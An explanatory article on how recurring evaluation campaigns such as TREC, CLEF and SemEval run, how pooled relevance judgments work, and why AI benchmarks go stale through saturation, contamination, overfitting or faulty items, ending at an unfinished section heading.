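# How recurring shared evaluation campaigns keep benchmarks current or let them become stale

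## What a shared evaluation campaign is and how one edition runs

A shared evaluation campaign is a recurring event in which organisers set a task, many teams run their systems on the same unseen test data, and the organisers score and compare the results. Researchers in search, machine translation and language understanding have worked this way for more than three decades. Many later campaigns follow the model of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992. Its thirty-fourth edition, in 2025, drew 73 groups from 23 countries (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*).

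A benchmark is a set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare systems. Benchmarks are often static, which means that the problems are published once, with no new edition planned, and anyone can download them, run a system at any time and report the score. A campaign adds an organiser who sets the rules and scores the answers, a calendar with deadlines, test data that no team sees until the final weeks, and a closing workshop. The workshop gives the people who know the test's faults best a regular occasion to change it, which a static benchmark lacks.

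Campaigns can also be less competitive than leaderboards. NIST ranks the submissions to TREC, but its guide for newcomers, *How to TREC*, says that nobody "wins" and that participants may not use their results in advertising or recruiting. The aim is to produce data that other researchers can keep using.

Terms vary slightly between campaigns. A task is one problem within a campaign; TREC calls it a track. An edition is one full cycle, usually a year, and a run is the output of one system on the test data.

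### From Cranfield to TREC and CLEF

The method is older than the campaigns. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, set out to find the best way to index scientific articles for search. They assembled 1,400 aerospace engineering abstracts, a little over 200 requests for information (accounts differ on the number), and judgments of which abstracts answered which request. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes the collection as a sensation because it gave researchers a common yardstick.

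By 1990 many were dissatisfied with how retrieval systems were evaluated. Ellen Voorhees of NIST gives the reasons in *TREC*, a 2007 history of the conference. Even groups that used the same data made no concerted effort to use the same measures or compare results across systems. The available collections were also small, and companies that sold search services doubted that findings on a few thousand documents would apply to their own collections. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton of Cornell University, a pioneer of automatic retrieval, pressed the search service DIALOG to adopt his techniques. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that DIALOG held back because nobody had tried them on a large collection.

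In 1991 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked NIST for a collection of about a million documents to use in TIPSTER, DARPA's text-processing programme. Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who built the collection, proposed opening it to everyone and holding a workshop where groups could compare their methods on it, and DARPA agreed.

Finding a million documents was hard when the web barely existed. Language Log's *TREC* (2025), a first-hand account, describes truckloads of magnetic tape, incompatible formats and efforts to get distribution rights. The first TREC, in 1992, used roughly 750,000 documents, and 22 groups took part. The collection published in 1993 held 1,077,909 documents, including newswire stories, patents and government notices.

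That first edition had two tasks. In the "ad hoc" task, systems searched a fixed set of documents for answers to new questions. In "routing", they matched a stream of new documents to fixed questions. NIST began adding tracks in 1994, including one in 1997 on searching across languages. In 2000 that track became a separate campaign, the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), because its founders thought Europe was a better place for multilingual work than the United States (Ferro, 2019, *What Happened in CLEF... For a While?*). CLEF, which has stood for Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum since 2010, groups its tasks into labs. These now range from identifying plants in photographs to detecting sexism in short videos. The 2025 edition had 14 labs and a record 254 attendees (Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Faggioli and colleagues, 2025, *Report on the 16th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation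 Forum*).

Two other campaigns come up repeatedly below. SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, tests systems that analyse the meaning of text. Since 2006, WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has invited teams to translate the same new texts and compared the results.

### One edition, step by step

One example is the TREC 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents and then has a language model write an answer that cites what the search found. The track was in its second edition and was the most popular of that year's ten tracks, with 23 participating groups.

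An edition starts with a proposal, usually from researchers outside NIST. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) allows proposers four pages to describe the task, the documents, the method of judging, the likely participants and what they expect to learn. A programme committee then chooses the tracks, and existing tracks have to reapply alongside new ones.

The coordinators of an accepted track prepare the data and write the guidelines. For the 2025 RAG track, they kept the previous year's large collection of web documents, cut into passages, and changed the questions. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that "narratives" of two or three sentences replaced short keyword queries. In one, the user asks how sport affects society and mentions athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training.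 Writing such narratives by hand would have been laborious, so the coordinators produced them by automatically expanding clusters of related queries. A language model also split each narrative into subtopics, and human annotators corrected the lists.

Meanwhile, teams build their systems on training data. At TREC, they typically get the test questions only two or three weeks before the deadline, which leaves little time to tune a system to them. Some organisers also limit the number of submissions. In *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*, Gehring (2026) reminded participants in a SemEval-2026 task that they could make one submission a day during the test phase.

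The RAG track's test set had 105 narratives. For the retrieval part, a run was a ranked list of 100 passages for each narrative. For the generation part, it was a set of answers of up to 400 words each, with citations attached to the sentences. NIST received 46 retrieval runs from 12 groups, including the coordinators' baselines. Each group also told NIST which runs it most wanted judged, since the assessors rarely have time for all of them.

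In 2025, NIST's assessors had time to judge only the three highest-priority runs from each group, and only 22 of the 105 narratives. The human-judged ranking of retrieval systems therefore rests on about a fifth of the questions that the teams answered. The assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 according to how many subtopics it covered in detail. A passage that covered one subtopic earned a 2, and one that covered four or more earned a 4.

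The main score was nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the list. Over the first 30 passages, the best run scored 0.693 and the worst 0.265. The coordinators' plain keyword search scored 0.347, which gives some idea of how much the newer methods added.

Participants then describe their methods in "notebook papers", which are not peer-reviewed, and present them at the workshop. The coordinators write the overview paper, the lasting record of a task's data, participants and results. TREC normally meets in November, but in 2025 it met online on 11 and 12 December, after what Soboroff and Awad call an "uncertain and challenging calendar".

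SemEval follows similar steps on a different schedule. The table compares the dates in SemEval's call for 2027 task proposals with TREC's usual dates, which come from NIST's guide for newcomers, its call for 2027 tracks and its 2026 *Call for Participation*.

| Step | SemEval-2027 | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals due | 13 April 2026 | 27 September of the year before |
| Decisions | 25 May 2026 | 16 October of the year before |
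| Data for building systems | Sample 15 July, training set 1 September 2026 | Spring |
| Test set released | 10 January 2027 | Two to three weeks before the deadline |
| Runs due | 31 January 2027 at the latest | June to August for most tracks |
| Scores returned | No separate date | About 30 September |
| Participants' papers due | February 2027 | October |
| Final versions due | April 2027 | January or February, after the workshop |
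| Workshop | Summer 2027 | November |

SemEval and TREC differ in when they produce the correct answers. SemEval's organisers must have the evaluation data ready by 1 December 2026, almost six weeks before any team sees it. In SemEval's 2027 task on how word meanings change over time, the benchmark already contains about 120,000 human annotations, covering 140 words in six languages. Because the answers already exist, a program can score each submission as it arrives. A search track cannot work this way, because nobody knows in advance which of a million documents answer a question. At TREC, assessors judge documents after teams submit their runs, and the runs determine which documents the assessors read.

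### Test collections and pooling

A search track leaves behind a set of data called a test collection. It consists of the documents, the questions (which TREC calls topics) and the relevance judgments, which record which documents answer each topic. Anyone who has all three can score a search system.

Cranfield's collection was small enough for people to judge every document against every request, but TREC's collections are too large for that. Voorhees says a standard ad hoc collection has 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, which would require at least 40 million judgments. Judging a random sample would not help either, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample of reasonable size would contain almost none.

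Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a way round this in 1975, but they never got the money to build the collection they planned. TREC took up their idea, which is to use the competing systems' results to choose which documents to judge. The organisers merge the top results of the submitted runs into a pool for each topic. The pool usually included the top 100 documents from each run. An assessor judges only the pool, and the organisers treat everything outside it as not relevant.

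In an invented example, three runs, A, B and C, each rank documents for one topic, and the organisers pool the top five from each. Because the lists overlap, the fifteen places hold only nine different documents, numbered 1 to 9. The assessor reads all nine and judges 1, 2, 6 and 8 relevant. Document 10 is also relevant, but no run ranked it in its top five, so nobody reads it and it counts as not relevant.

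| Run | Top five documents | Relevant ones found | Share of the four known | Share of the true five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| B | 2, 1, 6, 3, 7 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| C | 8, 2, 1, 9, 6 | 4 | 100% | 80% |

The missed document makes all three runs look better than they are, since each gets credit for a larger share of the relevant material than it found. But it inflates their scores in the same proportion, so the order C, B, A stands. Pooling depends on missed documents not favouring one run over another. When that condition holds, the comparison is sound even though the absolute figures can be wrong. Harman and the computer scientist Justin Zobel each found that early TREC pools missed relevant documents, and Soboroff and Awad report that the gaps fell evenly across the runs.

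A system that arrives later has less protection. Suppose a fourth system returns documents 10, 1, 2, 6 and 11, of which only the last is irrelevant. It has found four relevant documents, as many as run C, but the old judgments give it credit for only three. Old pools can thus be biased against new kinds of system, but the temptation to reuse them is strong. Once the judgments exist, a researcher can test a new idea in an afternoon without hiring anyone, and NIST distributes the collections for that purpose. Each edition of a search track therefore tends to leave behind a static benchmark.

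### Who does the work and who pays

Volunteers do most of the organising. NIST does not pay TREC track coordinators, and the RAG track's coordinators in 2025 came from the University of Waterloo, Microsoft and a small company, Zipf AI. SemEval rejects any proposal with a single organiser and recommends at least three or four. A SemEval task's organisers check that annotators agree, clear the licences, supply a baseline system and scoring software, run the website and the submission page, manage the peer review of participants' papers, and write the task's own paper. They also promise to keep the data available afterwards.

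NIST pays assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, to judge relevance, and trains them for each track. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues for doing this centrally because experience "counts for a lot", both in the technical work and in managing people. Few research groups could also afford to build a large collection alone, and if a company built one, much of the benefit would go to its rivals.

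The best public figures on costs and returns come from a study of TREC's economic effects that NIST commissioned from Rowe and colleagues. By their year-by-year accounts, TREC cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million, DARPA $5.9 million, and other government agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, $10.1 million. Non-government bodies such as the University of Waterloo paid the remaining $1.9 million. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar returned between $3.35 and $5.07 to researchers. This estimate is less certain than the cost figures because it relies on what survey respondents thought TREC had saved them, and people who had benefited were probably more likely to respond.

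NIST does not guarantee its support from year to year. In its call for 2027 tracks, NIST says it cannot predict its resources that far ahead, and it requires every proposal to include a plan for writing topics and judging results without relying on those resources.

CLEF has run without the backing of a government agency. A European research project supported it from 2010 to 2013, and in October 2013, as that support ended, the CLEF community founded a non-profit, the CLEF Association. The 2014 edition was the first to run without a major European project. It relied only on volunteer work and membership fees, and Ferro found that participation stayed at about its earlier level. A different institution hosts the event each year, chosen through competitive bidding. Under the CLEF Initiative's *CLEF Evaluation Labs and Conference Template for Bids*, the 2027 host must collect the membership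 fees and pass them to the association.

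## What it means for a benchmark to become stale

A benchmark is stale when its users can no longer learn what they want to know from its scores. Several different problems can cause this. Most campaigns supply new test questions every year, which helps with only some of these problems.

### Six causes

The best-known cause is saturation, when the leading systems score close to the highest achievable score and the differences between them are too small to mean much. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is a clear case. The best model in the original 2021 paper scored 6.9%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists five models between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five problems.

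Saturation can simply mean that the models have solved the task. If the problems are a fair sample of a skill and the answer key is right, near-perfect scores show that the models have that skill, and the organisers can move on to something harder. Saturation also depends on which systems are being compared, since a test that cannot separate the five best models may still separate the next fifty.

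In stagnation, the top systems score about the same but well below the ceiling. The top five models on LiveBench, a general test whose organisers regularly replace its questions, scored about 79%, within 1.09 percentage points of each other. Many questions remained unsolved, but readers could not tell from the scores which model was best. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too coarse to pick up real differences. A change in model design can end stagnation. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example. Some researchers use "saturation" for both conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines it as a reduced ability to separate the models of interest, "often but not always near a scale ceiling".

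Contamination means that test items, or close variants, were in a model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Akhtar and colleagues describe an experiment by Deng and colleagues (2024), who removed parts of real test questions and asked models to fill the gaps. GPT-4 and Claude succeeded at a rate that is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data.

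Adaptive overfitting can inflate benchmark scores even when no test questions have leaked. Suppose a team builds twenty variants of a model, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tries them all on the same 500 questions. Their scores will differ by luck. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will score about 83% on average, and the team will choose it. On 500 new questions, its score will drop back to about 80%. Many teams tuning against one test for years can inflate scores further. Researchers detect this by writing a new test in the same way as the original and comparing the scores. Developers can also tune a model towards a benchmark deliberately. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites Llama 4, which Meta fine-tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks.

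Some tests have faulty items or judgments. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, and in 6.49% of MMLU's questions overall. A model can lose marks on such questions for correct answers. If the answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a perfect model scores 94%, and any model that scores higher has matched some of the mistakes. Programs that mark answers can also be wrong. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, some tests reject working code. In a search collection, the equivalent fault is a relevant document that no assessor read.

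Finally, a test can become stale because no one needs its task any more, even if its scores are still accurate and well spread out. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, gives equal weight to unscrambling the letters of a word and reasoning about cause and effect. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the unscrambling task may be obsolete for anyone developing reasoning models.

It is seldom possible to tell from a leaderboard alone which of these problems a test has. Five models that all score 94% may have mastered the subject, memorised the questions or lost points to errors in the answer key. To find out, someone has to read the items, write new ones or ask users what they need. The problems also overlap. Akhtar and colleagues record contamination as a known issue with MATH-500, so its near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of mathematical skill than they seem.

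San Joaquin and colleagues recommend repairing a stale benchmark if the problem is leaked items or a few wrong labels, and usually retiring it if the task is obsolete. They set no numerical thresholds for either decision. A campaign's yearly test set deals most directly with contamination and adaptive overfitting, because teams cannot memorise or tune against questions that do not exist yet. It relieves saturation only if the new questions are harder. New questions can also introduce new errors, and they do not help if the task itself is obsolete.

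### Score curves up to 2022

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) looked for these patterns in 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. They traced the record score on each benchmark over time and kept the curves with at least five successive records over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, which they sorted by shape using an algorithm.

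| Shape of the record-score curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little further gain | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

About a third of the curves had therefore flattened. Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results. A flat curve may also rise again, since the 241 curves that eventually jumped would have looked finished before they did.

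Many benchmarks never became popular enough to go stale. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones began in competitions. The comparison therefore showed no clear advantage to starting in a competition, but with numbers this small it could easily have missed one.

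The underlying data, from Papers With Code, were incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked them by reading 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 datasets, and found 14 with results that were records when published but were missing from the website. From this they estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all record results. An estimate based on 14 papers is rough, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over a half. Missing records could make a curve look flatter or more abrupt than it was.

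### A saturation index

Ott and colleagues described the shapes of curves but did not say how close scores must be before a benchmark counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues proposed a number for this. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

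The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the amount of chance variation one would expect in that gap. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of test questions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the square root of n as the "effective" size of the test.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap, a measure of its chance variation: √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ].
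3. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error.
4. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1: index = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high".

Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 0.90. The effective size is √1,000, or about 31.6. The two variance terms are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, which sum to 0.1636. Dividing by 31.6 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.072. The gap of 0.02 is then 0.28 standard errors, and the index is about 0.93, which indicates very high saturation.

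This result depends heavily on the first step. With all 1,000 questions in the formula instead of 31.6, the standard error shrinks to 0.0128, R rises to 1.56, and the index falls to about 0.09, so the same scores count as low saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size, and did not derive it from statistical theory. The usual formula, which Miller (2024) sets out for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the full number of questions, n, as long as they are independent. The table shows both versions for the five benchmarks for which Akhtar and colleagues give worked figures. Their index is in the fourth column, and the last two columns are calculated from the same data using the full n.

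| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 2.9 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | 4.2 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | 8.7 | Below 0.001 |

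The order of the five hardly changes, but the labels do. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from high saturation to none worth mentioning.

There are good reasons to use a somewhat larger standard error than the usual formula gives. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. The square root increases the standard error much more than either correction, by a factor of 5.6 on a test of 1,000 questions and about ten on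 one the size of DROP.

Another of Miller's recommendations has the opposite effect. When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so this "paired" comparison removes some of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, it cuts the variance of the difference in scores by a third. But the analyst needs each model's answers to each question, which a leaderboard that shows only total scores does not provide.

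The square-root version of the index overstates saturation, but putting the full n back would make the index understate it. The first and fifth models are the two ends of a sorted list, so there will be a gap between them even if all five are equally good. If their errors are independent, the average gap will be about 1.6 ordinary standard errors. The gaps for MATH-500 and the invented example are both slightly smaller, so the five models may well be equally good in both cases, even though the full-n index is low. A better index would start from the gap that five equally good models would produce.

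The formula also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling, which is half of the definition. That is why LiveBench, at 79%, has a higher index than MATH-500, at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high value can reflect stagnation rather than saturation, and that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. "Saturated" in their results therefore means only that the leading scores are close together. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) instead rates a benchmark on three separate scales: how well it separates strong models from weak ones, how much room the best models still have to improve, and how widely developers of leading models use it.

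### The 60-benchmark study

Akhtar and colleagues used their index to study which kinds of benchmark last. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring method and a usable leaderboard. They also searched highly cited papers and added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final set had 60 benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

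Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. The 48% applies to well-known tests that developers still report, because the selection left out the many benchmarks that hardly anyone uses and tests without good leaderboards. The count also depends on the square root in the formula. Without it, two of the three highest-scoring examples in the table would drop below 0.7.

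Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, meaning that models' scores were tightly bunched: 42.9% of those less than 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average saturation index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression that held other properties constant, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression fitted the data closely, though this is not strong evidence with only 60 benchmarks and about ten predictors. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for any test that stays the same, but say that their data cannot establish the cause. Benchmarks can also lose their power to separate models while still new, since more than four in ten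 in the youngest group were already saturated.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. If the invented test above had 16,000 questions instead of 1,000 and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.93 to 0.73. The practical advice still holds, since more questions make it possible to detect smaller differences. But the result does not show that models take longer to master a large test.

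A benchmark's popularity did not clearly explain its saturation. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated on average, but they also tended to be older. After allowing for age, Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between citations and saturation, which was not significant (p = 0.12). Saturation was even more weakly correlated with how fast citations accumulated (0.13) and how many developer reports used the benchmark (0.05). However, in a sample of 60, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, so citations may still have a modest effect.

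Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than tests written by crowdworkers, who are paid by the task online. The crowdsourced tests were older on average, which explains part of the difference, but the expert-written tests were less saturated even at similar ages. Age also seemed to explain the apparent advantage of multilingual tests, which were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 months for English-only tests. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference to saturation.

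In the finding most relevant to campaigns, Akhtar and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and concluded that secrecy alone does not protect a test. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and an earlier version of the paper counted eight, so the classification was open to dispute. With only four private benchmarks, one crossing the 0.7 line changes their saturated share by 25 percentage points. The study could therefore have detected only a very large benefit from secrecy, and it is fairer to say that it found no difference than that secrecy has no protective effect.

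A campaign offers more than secrecy because it normally writes new questions for each edition, while a private benchmark may use the same hidden questions for years. Akhtar and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this renewal. Their 60 benchmarks include the translation campaign WMT, but they recorded each benchmark's properties once and did not track refreshed test sets. They still recommend regular updates, although two of their own examples, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, add new questions over time and both had a high index. New questions of the same difficulty can keep a test uncontaminated without spreading out the scores of the best models.

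### What leaderboards leave out

All these results depend on public leaderboards, which are often incomplete. Akhtar and colleagues note that many are out of date, and that leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different scoring methods. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores for MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models did best. A developer may drop a test because it is saturated, or for reasons of cost or marketing. Either way, the top five models on the leaderboard may no longer be the five best.

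Models have also improved quickly since Akhtar and colleagues collected their data. They named ARC-AGI as an expert-designed benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later and harder version, in September 2026. Scores rose just as fast on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems also among the 60. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%.

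Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, had the lowest index of the five benchmarks in the table, with 11.4 points between the first and fifth models. The top two models are now 0.6 points apart, at 55.5% and 54.9%, according to *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm lists the exam among its "legacy" evaluations, along with MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, and its main index now uses HLE-Diamond instead.

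## Who decides whether a task runs again

A task in TREC, CLEF or SemEval runs for one edition unless its organisers apply to run it again and a committee accepts. The campaigns publish their rules in yearly calls for proposals. The rules differ in how much an existing task has to change and how much they favour new tasks.

### The written rules

Existing TREC tracks compete with new proposals for places. In its call for 2027, NIST says the programme committee will generally have to end an existing track to admit a new one, so some years may have no new tracks. Coordinators who want to continue must explain how the next edition fits into a longer plan. The committee looks for a strong advocate who will coordinate the track, enough interested researchers, suitable documents and assessors, and a good fit with the other tracks. Proposers must plan for judging without NIST's help, so a useful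 track could lose its place just because nobody else can pay for assessors.

TRECVID, NIST's sister campaign to TREC for video search, used to choose its tasks informally. It could run at most seven at a time, and when it received more proposals than that, its committee introduced a formal procedure with much the same criteria as TREC's. In explaining the change, TRECVID did not mention worn-out tests.

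SemEval explicitly prefers an innovative new task to a rerun if the two proposals are otherwise equal. A rerun must cover substantially new ground, and one addition, such as a single new language, is not enough. SemEval's examples of good reasons for a rerun are a new form of evaluation, new genres or subject areas, and a large increase in scale. The examples do not include fresh test questions of the same kind, although fresh questions are the main protection against contamination and adaptive overfitting.

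CLEF asks for more evidence about a lab's earlier editions. Its *Call for Lab Proposals* for 2026 required the organisers of a continuing lab to give the number of participants and runs for each task, explain why another edition was needed, list the changes and discuss the lessons learned. Organisers of new labs had to explain why the community needed them. *Report on the 15th Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum* (Di Nunzio, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the criteria CLEF used for its 2024 labs, including novelty, relevance, the likely number of participants and the quality of the organising team.

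NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has run a competition track since 2017, and every competition needs a new proposal each year. NeurIPS asks its reviewers whether a competition differs meaningfully from earlier rounds and what is new in any reused data. It also asks how the organisers will deal with contamination and with overfitting to the leaderboard. TREC, SemEval and CLEF mention neither problem in their calls.

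Other campaigns require less of returning tasks. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) welcomes problems that are new or "worthy of continued research". Its *Call for Tasks* for 2027 gives relevance and readiness as the selection criteria and includes a proposal form only for new tasks. The Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE) favours tracks that introduce a new paradigm or produce a large amount of useful data, but has no separate criteria for returning ones. FIRE (2026) does bar a team from offering a track the following year if none of its organisers attends the meeting.

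TREC and CLEF both choose the next edition's tasks before the current edition's workshop. Proposals for TREC 2027 were due three days before NIST expected to return the 2026 scores, and the committee was to decide a month before the 2026 workshop. CLEF chose its 2026 labs by 4 August 2025, five weeks before the 2025 labs met in Madrid. The early dates allow organisers of new tasks to attend the workshop, where CLEF expects them to advertise their tasks. They also mean that discussing a task's faults at the workshop can influence how the next edition runs, but not whether it runs.

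### What the committees have decided

TREC and CLEF both require every existing task to reapply, but their recent turnover has been very different.

| Campaign | Tasks in the first year | Continued | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 2025 to 2026 | 10 tracks | 4 | 3 |
| CLEF, 2024 to 2025 | 14 labs | 13 | 1 |
| CLEF, 2025 to 2026 | 14 labs | 14 | 2 |

The number of participating groups does not explain which TREC tracks continued. Soboroff and Awad report that the tracks on biomedical answers and on assessing news articles each had ten groups, but neither returned in 2026. The track on choosing between language models had six groups and the one on questions about videos had seven, and both continued. They do not give reasons, and some coordinators may not have reapplied.

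The TREC figures may also overstate how much changed. One of the three additions NIST lists for 2026, a track on following a news topic over time, was postponed from 2025. Tracks can also return under another name. The conversational search track that ended in 2025 had replaced one on the same subject that ran from 2019 to 2022.

Nearly every lab at CLEF comes back. The campaign received 23 proposals for 2024 and accepted 14, two of them new. For 2025 it received 20 and again accepted 14. CLEF's *Preface* to the 2025 proceedings names only one new lab, TalentCLEF, on matching skills and job titles. All 14 of the 2025 labs appear in CLEF's *Labs*, the list for 2026.

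These figures suggest that existing labs had much better odds than other applicants. Only one of the 2024 labs, on predicting the course of disease, was missing in 2025. If each lab made one proposal, at most one of the six rejected proposals came from an existing lab, and only one of the six or seven other applicants won a place. Continuing labs may well have written better proposals, since they already had data, software and a following. Even so, a process that renews almost every lab puts little pressure on one that has become stale.

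A CLEF lab can, however, keep its name and replace its tasks. CheckThat!, a lab on tools for fact-checkers, had six tasks in 2024. Only one of them, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, returned in 2025, when the lab had four tasks, and the organisers dropped it for 2026. *CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, 2025) describes the 2026 edition as two follow-up tasks and one new one. No task ran in all three years, so counting labs alone would miss most of the change.

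### The case for compulsory reapplication

Yearly reapplication is supposed to prevent staleness by making worn-out tasks compete with new proposals. Reviewers would replace a worn-out task before its scores mislead many people if they can see that it is worn out, have a better proposal available, and can end the old task with little difficulty. Each condition holds only some of the time.

Reviewers often lack the evidence to recognise a stale task. CLEF's participation figures show whether teams are still interested, but interest can grow even when results aren't improving. The number of groups in TREC's ad hoc search task rose from 26 in 1994 to 41 in 1999, yet Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, found no overall improvement in the typical or the best TREC systems from 1994 to 2005.

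SemEval comes closer to checking for saturation, since it asks whether there is room for improvement over the baseline systems. But a weak baseline can leave plenty of room even when last year's best systems all scored near the maximum. SemEval suggests including a language model among the baselines, which makes the check stricter. Its reviewers are subject experts who may not know recent SemEval tasks, so they rely heavily on the proposal's account of the last edition. The organisers of a rerun already have every team's scores and could easily report how far apart the top five were.

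Some campaigns have alternatives to repeating a task. CLEF received six more proposals than it had places for in 2025 and nine more in 2024, and TRECVID received so many that it had to formalise its procedure. There are no results to show whether the rejected proposals would have made better tests, because they did not run in those editions.

Ending a task is a greater loss when it leaves no reusable test collection. Traditional search tracks leave one, but tracks in which systems write their own answers do not yet, because, as Soboroff and Awad explain, assessors' judgments of old answers cannot be matched to newly written ones. These tracks are the most popular kind. If TREC ended its RAG track, for example, later systems could not be scored in the same way without new human judging.

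Requiring organisers to reapply helps remove neglected tasks, even if reviewers are poor judges of staleness. Someone has to want the task enough to write a proposal and spend a year running it, usually unpaid. When nobody does, the task ends without anyone having to prove that it is stale. This does not remove stale tasks whose organisers are still enthusiastic.

### What reapplication can cost

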